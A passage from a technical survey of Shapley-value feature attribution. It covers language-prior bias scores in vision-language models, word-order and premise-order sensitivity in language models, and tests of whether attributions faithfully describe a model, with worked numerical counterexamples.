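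$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\varnothing) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. A player with positive credit pulls the model towards the answer it would give without looking. With $\bar\phi_T$ and $\bar\phi_V$ as the average credits of the text and image players, the bias score is

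$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \left[\ln(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_V}) - \ln 2\right].$$

The bracket lowers the score when the image pulls the model away from its text-only answer. Neither formula uses the correct answer.

KernelSHAP can estimate these credits, but 1,500 coalitions take 23 seconds per question. Seq2SHAP replaces the calculation with a trained explainer:

1. For each training example, run the model on 512 coalitions, blocking its attention to the absent tokens, and store the outputs.
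2. Fit KernelSHAP's regression to the stored outputs to get target attributions.
3. Train a small Transformer to predict the targets. Its inputs are the model's middle-layer representation of each token and the distance between the full answer and the text-only answer.
4. For a new question, run the model once with the image and once without, then run the explainer once. Shift its outputs so that they add up to the correct total.

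This takes 0.13 seconds. The resulting bias scores correlate at about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's on two data sets, one of which was not in the explainer's training data. But the correlation compares only one score per question, and the explainer's inputs include a number closely related to that score. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the credit for each word or image region is right.

### What the bias score adds

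The study covers nine models with 2 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, two earlier Qwen models, InternVL3, Tarsier and Molmo2. The main test, VLind-Bench-LP, pairs pictures that contradict common sense with statements to judge true or false. The models got 53% to 71% right. For most of them, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues had shrunk the images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side.

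Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores to 15% in the tenth with the highest. A wrong answer had a higher bias score than a right one 83.5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on two data sets of ordinary pictures, this was true only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

By efficiency, the credits add up to $v(N)$, which gets lower as the final answer moves away from the text-only answer. In VLind-Bench-LP, the text-only answer is usually wrong by design and there are only two options, so moving away from it usually means being right. This explains the contrast above, and it means that much of the correlation with accuracy is built into the test. Comparing the answers with and without the image might predict errors nearly as well as the Shapley values do, but the paper's ablations don't test this.

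The split between text and image also needs care. Suppose the question alone has a value of 1, the image alone 0, and the two together −5 because the image overrides the prior.

| Order of entry | Credit to question | Credit to image |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then image | 1 | −6 |
| Image, then question | −5 | 0 |
| Average | −2 | −3 |

By itself, the question pushes the model toward the text-only answer. It still gets negative credit for that answer because the Shapley value assigns it an equal share of an interaction that depends on the picture.

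Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also added the score to the training loss. This raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, with gains in seven of eight models. They do not report accuracy on ordinary questions after this training, and a penalty for agreeing with the text-only answer could lower it.

In another experiment, they searched for an opening instruction that lowered the score for each individual question. This corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers, compared with 7 using a fixed instruction. Because any change to a wrong answer on a true-or-false question corrects it, they would also have to run the search on the right answers to tell whether it helps overall.

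### How much word order matters to large language models

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shuffled the words in standard language tests. On MNLI, the sentence pairs used to train the BERT inference models, open-weight language models kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, a harder inference test, they kept at most 27%. Shuffling lowered performance most on a test of whether sentences are grammatical and least on film reviews.

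The pattern across tasks matches the BERT-era attributions, which gave positions little credit in some sentiment sentences and much more in subject–verb agreement. It doesn't support a general claim that language models ignore word order, since a model that ignored it would lose no accuracy when the order changed. The models' remaining accuracy on MNLI probably reflects the data as much as the models, because the words alone are often enough to predict the answer.

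*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models finished reasoning, with all its words shuffled, for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The models still answered 62% to 90% of the problems correctly. Replacing the words with random ones cut accuracy to below 3%. However, the models only had to extract an answer from the reasoning, which presumably often contains it, so the result isn't evidence that word order is unimportant for solving the problems.

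Measurements inside the models also suggest that they use word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, but 0.22 when it received scrambled words. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so the models appear to encode the words first and their order in later layers.

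How well a model restores scrambled text depends partly on whether it reasons step by step. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, none of the twelve models restored more than 32% of four-character idioms when answering directly, but DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 62% with step-by-step reasoning, up from 20%.

### The order of premises

A sound model should give the same answer whatever order the premises are in. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xinyun Chen and others in which performance fell by more than 30% when the premises were not in the order the reasoning uses them. Jiang and Zhai found almost no effect in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models a list of facts like "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about two of the people. Reshuffling the list changed the accuracy of the GPT models by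 at most 1.4 percentage points.

These results needn't conflict. Jiang and Zhai compared one random order of premises with another, whereas the 2024 study compared a helpful order with unhelpful ones. Wording mattered more than order in Jiang and Zhai's test. Rewriting every premise in the style of "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and a further 11 for GPT-5. GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, got over 99% right in both wordings for lists of up to 1,024 people.

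Where order effects appear, they vary by model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse.

A model whose answer stays the same when its input is reordered may still represent the order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters the same rules in 50 different orders. The more accurate models represented the different orders more distinctly. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, though the lowest was no longer significant after adjusting for model size. Methods like OSV credit only changes in the output, so a model could represent order internally even if positions received zero credit.

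### Choosing which output to explain

No published work appears to apply OSV, OrdShap or asymmetric Shapley values to the words of a prompt for a generative model. In the closest work, *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) value the parts of an instruction file for an AI agent. They allow only orders in which each rule or script enters after the parts it depends on. They argue that scoring a file that refers to a missing script would measure how the agent handles a broken file rather than what the script is worth.

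Shapley values divide up a number, but a generative model produces text. *TokenSHAP* (2024) therefore scores each coalition by how similar the model's response to it is to the response to the full prompt. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" may count as very similar, so a word that reverses the answer could get little credit. The printed algorithm also takes the unweighted average score of coalitions that include a word and subtracts the unweighted average of those that don't. This doesn't generally give Shapley values, because it omits Shapley's weights for coalitions of different sizes.

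Another option is to keep the original response and ask how probable the model finds it when parts of the prompt are missing. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses a different attribution method, scores a span of text this way. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Shapley values are linear, so each input's value for this score is the sum of its values for the separate tokens. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley guarantees assume a fixed output for each input, while language models usually choose their words partly at random. Using this score also avoids that problem.

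But each term treats the earlier part of the response as given. Suppose the answer is "No, it damages the liver". The prompt may have determined the "No", which then makes the rest likely. The calculation for "damages" takes the "No" as given, so it leaves out the prompt's influence through that word. This omission should grow with the length of the response, since *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) finds that later tokens depend more on what the model has already written. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues describe a version of their method with a separate game for each response token, but they have not tested it.

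### Shuffling a prompt for a left-to-right model

In BERT, each word's representation can depend on the words on both sides, whereas in a left-to-right model it can depend only on earlier words. In "dog bites man", a left-to-right model represents "dog" the same way whatever follows, and only the representation of "man" can reflect all three words. Moving a question from the end of a document to the beginning therefore changes how the model processes the whole document, even though the meaning stays the same. Position credit would include this effect along with any use of grammar.

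An analyst who shuffles the words of a prompt would have to keep the last ones fixed, because the model predicts what follows them. Shuffling "The capital of France is" into "is France The of capital", for example, changes the task from predicting the word after "is" to predicting the word after "capital". The instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's would also have to stay fixed.

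The size of the shuffled pieces also affects accuracy. In the AIME experiment, shuffling tokens instead of whole words cut accuracy to 1% for one model and 3% for another, because it broke up the words. Shuffling the words of a long prompt also mixes instructions with evidence and separates names from the facts about them. *The Order Effect* (2025) finds that shuffling hurts more as inputs get longer, and suggests that shuffled text is unlike anything in the models' training data. Any of these effects could produce a large credit for positions.

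Combining OSV with the noun swaps described earlier would make the test easier to interpret. For example, in a long prompt containing "the doctors visited the lawyers", only "doctors" and "lawyers" might have order features and swap places, so the calculation would include only two extra players.

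## How to check whether an attribution describes the model

Correctly calculated Shapley values can still mislead people about a network, for example if the filling-in rule runs the network on inputs it would never normally receive. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a network trained on ordinary data, so the available tests are all indirect.

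### Planted features

One approach is to train a network on data in which only a known feature predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* with photographs of easily confused bird species. They tossed a coin to decide whether each photo kept its label or got the other species' label, so nothing in the original picture predicted the label. Then they altered every photo in one of the two classes, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours in part of the image. A network that is still highly accurate must be using the altered region.

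Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A faithful explanation of one of these 70 should put nearly all its credit, in absolute value, on the region where the alteration could appear. SHAP put 69% there on average, the most of the five methods tested. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so spreading the credit evenly would have put 40% there. SHAP also gave faint watermarks less credit than conspicuous ones, although people most need help finding the faint ones.

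Some of the shortfall may be estimation error. The score adds up absolute values, so errors outside the region accumulate instead of cancelling. Another possible cause is that SHAP hides parts of the picture. A network whose output doesn't depend on the bird in a complete photo might depend on it when other parts are hidden. Credit for the bird would then accurately describe the network's behavior on those inputs, even though the test counts it as a mistake.

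Zhou and colleagues also let the original pictures keep some predictive power, by preserving each label with a probability $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Shapley's rule then sets a minimum for the altered region's share. Treat the region and the rest of the picture as two players, with accuracy as the value. For a perfect network, the region alone and the whole picture both have a value of 1, knowing nothing has a value of 0.5, and the rest alone has some value $a$ of at most $r$. The region's share of the credit is

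$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\right]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - a \ge 1.5 - r.$$

SHAP's credit for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its credit for the other alterations showed no such trend. This doesn't prove that the software was wrong, because the software divided single predictions among many parts of the image, whereas the bound divides accuracy between two parts.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up marker words in film reviews and online comments. In one version, a marker determined the label only if a second special word also appeared in the text. In another, every planted text contained the same two markers, and the label depended on which came first. Networks trained on the planted data got at least 99.7% of the planted test examples right, while networks trained on the original data got 50%, so the markers must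 have been responsible for the higher accuracy.

The table shows how well three methods found the two markers when the markers' order determined the label. The score is the share of markers ranked among the top two words, and the ranges cover three data sets.

| | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.51–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81–0.92 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.66–0.85 | 0.71–0.78 |

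The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a good result on one type of network is weak evidence that the method will work on another. Each number comes from a single training run.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test Shapley values, but the exact values are easy to calculate. Suppose the network gives the right label a probability of 1 when both markers are present and 0.5 when either is missing. Each marker then gets 0.25, whether the label depends on the markers' order or only on both being present. Ordinary Shapley values would therefore score perfectly on this test without revealing that order mattered.

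Zhou and colleagues recommend a preliminary test before explaining the real network, which is to train another network that has to use a planted feature and check whether the attribution method finds it. But planted features are usually simpler than what a network learns from real data, and the network in the test isn't the one people want to explain.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on the trained model. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains the same type of network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. An explanation that depends on the model should change substantially in both tests.

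Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers the researchers randomized. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the credits no longer matched the originals.

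Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the task. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and random networks may both respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld instead trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different pictures for the trained and random networks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

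The randomization check can also rank methods in the wrong order. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy pictures have little in common. A faithful explanation should partly survive randomization. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so its Shapley value is zero before and after. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomization but better when they tested the explanations by blurring parts of the image.

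The result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The high cosine similarity suggests that the method fails the test, while the low overlap suggests that it passes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also compares explanations of different random networks with one another, which gives a useful baseline. In its hurricane example, the trained network's explanations were less similar to those of random networks than the random networks' explanations were to each other.

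Shapley values pass the randomization test almost automatically because they depend only on the model's outputs for the filled-in inputs, so they generally change when randomization changes those outputs. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that a Shapley-based method passed on a simple network, as did every method it was compared with. Passing rules out a method that ignores the model, but it doesn't show that the filling-in rule was suitable or that the credits are right.

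### Removing features and retraining

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The opposite test keeps only those features. If $E$ is the set of highest-ranked features and $f$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, the two scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } E).$$

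A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Unlike randomization, these tests use the network and input being explained.

Zhou and colleagues point out that overlapping features are a problem for this test too. In the 1 OR 1 example, whichever value is removed first would wrongly appear useless.

The scores also depend on how the network handles text with missing words. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with ones they had also trained on texts with most of the words missing. The extra training made the models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on texts with randomly removed words. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the highest comprehensiveness score that a random search could find also fell, from 56 to 32 points.

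Training on reduced texts makes the test fairer but produces a different network, so someone who has to explain a network already in use can't rely on this approach.

The random search tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best score, using the same number of model calls as the other methods. For sufficiency, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. That result doesn't make it a better explanation of the model, because it directly optimizes the score, whereas a Shapley value divides the whole prediction fairly among the words, including those that count against the prediction.

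Sara Hooker and others proposed a test in 2019 that removes the highest-ranked features from the training data as well and retrains the network. A fall in accuracy should then reflect lost information, because the new network has learned from inputs with the same features removed. But the new network can also learn to use a substitute for a removed feature. If a researcher removes the first coin from the copied-coin example and retrains, the new model can use the copy and do just as well. The test would then reject an explanation that correctly gave the first coin all the credit. Retraining therefore measures which features can't be replaced by others in the data, and these may differ from the features the original network used.

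### Repeatability

Explanations should also stay much the same when nothing important has changed. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure this with the Explanation Reliability Index. They make a small change, calculate the average distance $\Delta$ between the explanations before and after, and convert it to a score:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

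A score of 1 means that the explanation stayed the same after a change such as adding noise to the input, adding a near-duplicate of a feature, moving to the next time step or using a later version of the network. The table shows the distances for recordings of brain activity, where lower is supposed to be better. SHAP here means DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks.

| | Input noise | Duplicate feature | Next time step | Later version |
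|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random scores look more reliable than SHAP in the last two columns, and the same happens with data on Norwegian electricity use. One SHAP distance for another data set is −0.2885, which is impossible under the definition. MCIR, a method that accounts for dependence between features, gets its perfect zeros "by construction", according to the paper. These results aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods.

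The duplicate test is also unfair to Shapley values. It drops the duplicate's credit and compares the remaining credits with those assigned when the input has no duplicate. In the copied-coin example with conditional filling-in, the first coin gets 0.25 when the copy is present and 0.5 when it isn't, so the test records a change. It would record no change if it added the two coins' shares before comparing.

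Even a well-designed repeatability test can't establish faithfulness. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score even if it is uninformative. A faithful explanation may also need to change between versions of a network, since models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). Vidal and Ferry also warn that explanations can be manipulated, which a repeatability score wouldn't necessarily reveal.

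### What attributions can't guarantee about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing for this purpose.

The theorem applies to methods that are "complete", meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom, and "linear". A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of terms, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its term were the whole model. The theorem also requires that some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range of changes the user is interested in, and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, which many neural networks can represent exactly.

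Suppose a model $f$ has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. A complete attribution method must give that feature a credit of $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves near 1.

| Model | Credit | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| $x$ up to 0.5, then $1 - x$ | 0 | Output falls |

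A positive credit doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero credit doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The last row shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose a user looks at the attributions and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". For each hypothesis, consider the lowest probability that the user chooses correctly, over all models for which that hypothesis is true. The theorem shows that these two probabilities add up to at most 1 for any rule based on the attributions. A user who ignores the attributions and picks the first hypothesis with probability $q$ already gets a total of $q + (1-q) = 1$.

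This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a calculation for random polynomials and experiments on eight standard data sets, where the methods can also fail on average.

SHAP with independent filling-in meets both conditions. Conditional filling-in fails the second because it can give credit to a copied coin whose term in the model is zero. Switching to conditional filling-in doesn't avoid the problem shown in the table, since the two rules agree when there is only one feature and the table's examples apply to both.

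The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is known to be linear, the attributions identify its behavior correctly. The gradient describes how the model responds to an infinitesimally small change in its input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model many times on suitable inputs. Lu and Datta took a similar approach to word order with their constructed failure cases.

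*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that separate credits for individual features can't represent even much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, but that credits for groups of features can.

### A decisive feature with zero credit

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to a decisive one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) restates this argument with a small classifier. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and all 12 combinations are equally likely. If feature 1 is 1, the classifier always predicts class 1. Otherwise it predicts class 0, 4 or 7, depending on features 2 and 3.

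For the input (1,1,2), the prediction is class 1, and feature 1 guarantees it. The value function is the average class number.

| Known features | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

(The paper prints 10/12 in one place where its own arithmetic requires 5/3.) With the usual weights for three features, the credit of feature 1 is

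$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac53\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=0.$$

Feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5, although neither can change the prediction while feature 1 keeps its value.

This example depends on averaging class numbers, which are only labels. If the value function is instead the probability of class 1, feature 1 gets 0.5 and the others get zero, as they should. More generally, a feature that guarantees the predicted class can't get zero when the value function is the probability of that class, because adding the feature never lowers the probability and must raise it at least once.

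In their second example, the model predicts a quantity, which avoids the objection. There are two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0. For the input (1,1), feature 1 again guarantees the output.

| Order of entry | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
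| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 changes the expected output in both orders, but in opposite directions, so the changes average to zero. An analyst who looked at each order separately would have seen that the zero didn't mean the feature was irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem, so it isn't limited to features with few possible values.

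The repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In both examples, the coalitions with value 1 are exactly those that contain feature 1, so feature 1 gets all the credit. For a model that predicts a quantity, the analyst can choose how much the output may change and still count as the same prediction.

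Proving such a guarantee for a large network is usually infeasible, so their software, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample of inputs. They compared nuSHAP's five highest-ranked features with SHAP's, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The average score ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data to about 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. The two tools often disagree, but the comparison can't establish which one is right because each calculates credit for a different game.

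The new value function also discards information. A feature that is enough to produce the prediction in 99.9% of cases has no value until another feature rules out the exceptions. Adding a feature can never remove a guarantee, so no feature gets negative credit, and the explanation can't show evidence against a prediction. If the sample is the training data, all the features of a patient with unique measurements get equal credit, which is the same problem that rare values cause for conditional averages.

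A defender of ordinary Shapley values can reply that the two sides mean different things by importance. For example, a model might approve a loan if the applicant has a high income or no debts, where the two features are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent. The model approves an applicant who has a high income and debts. Her income has a Shapley value of 0.375 and her debts have −0.125. By Létoffé and colleagues' definition, her debts are irrelevant because her income already guarantees approval. She needs that answer if she wants to know whether paying off her debts would change the decision, but an auditor checking whether the model ever counts debts against people needs the Shapley value.

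*cc-Shapley* discusses another definition, under which a feature with no statistical link to the outcome should get no importance. By this standard, breakfast should get none in the diabetes example. No test can settle which definition is correct, so anyone who claims that an attribution method is faithful needs to specify what its numbers are supposed to measure.

### Which tests the order-aware methods have had

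Researchers have tested the order-aware methods less thoroughly than ordinary attributions. A dash in the table means there appears to be no published result.

| Test | OSV | OrdShap | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Duplicate detectors | Artificial tokens with known values | Simulated fair and unfair admissions |
| Removing features | – | Masking after shuffling | – |
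| Retraining | – | – | Networks trained on shortened brain recordings |
| Constructed failure cases | Three language tasks | – | – |
| Random weights or labels | – | – | – |
| Reliability index | – | – | – |

The planted markers would be a good next test for OSV. Their positions should get credit when the label depends on which marker comes first, and no credit when it depends only on both markers being present. The earlier two-word example suggests the difference between these cases could be small with the absolute version of OSV. The test would show whether that difference remains visible in long texts with a trained network and sampled orders.

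A researcher can also run a more specific version of the randomization test by giving every position in the sentence the same position embedding, so that BERT's output no longer depends on word order. The position credits in OSV and the slopes in OrdShap should then fall to zero. Exact calculations are certain to pass, so the test would mainly reveal software bugs or sampling errors.

Asymmetric Shapley values are harder to test in these ways because, by design, they can credit a cause that the network ignores. A planted-feature test would count this as an error even if the calculation were perfect. A suitable test would need a known causal structure as well as a known model, and the correct answer would still depend on the order the analyst chose.
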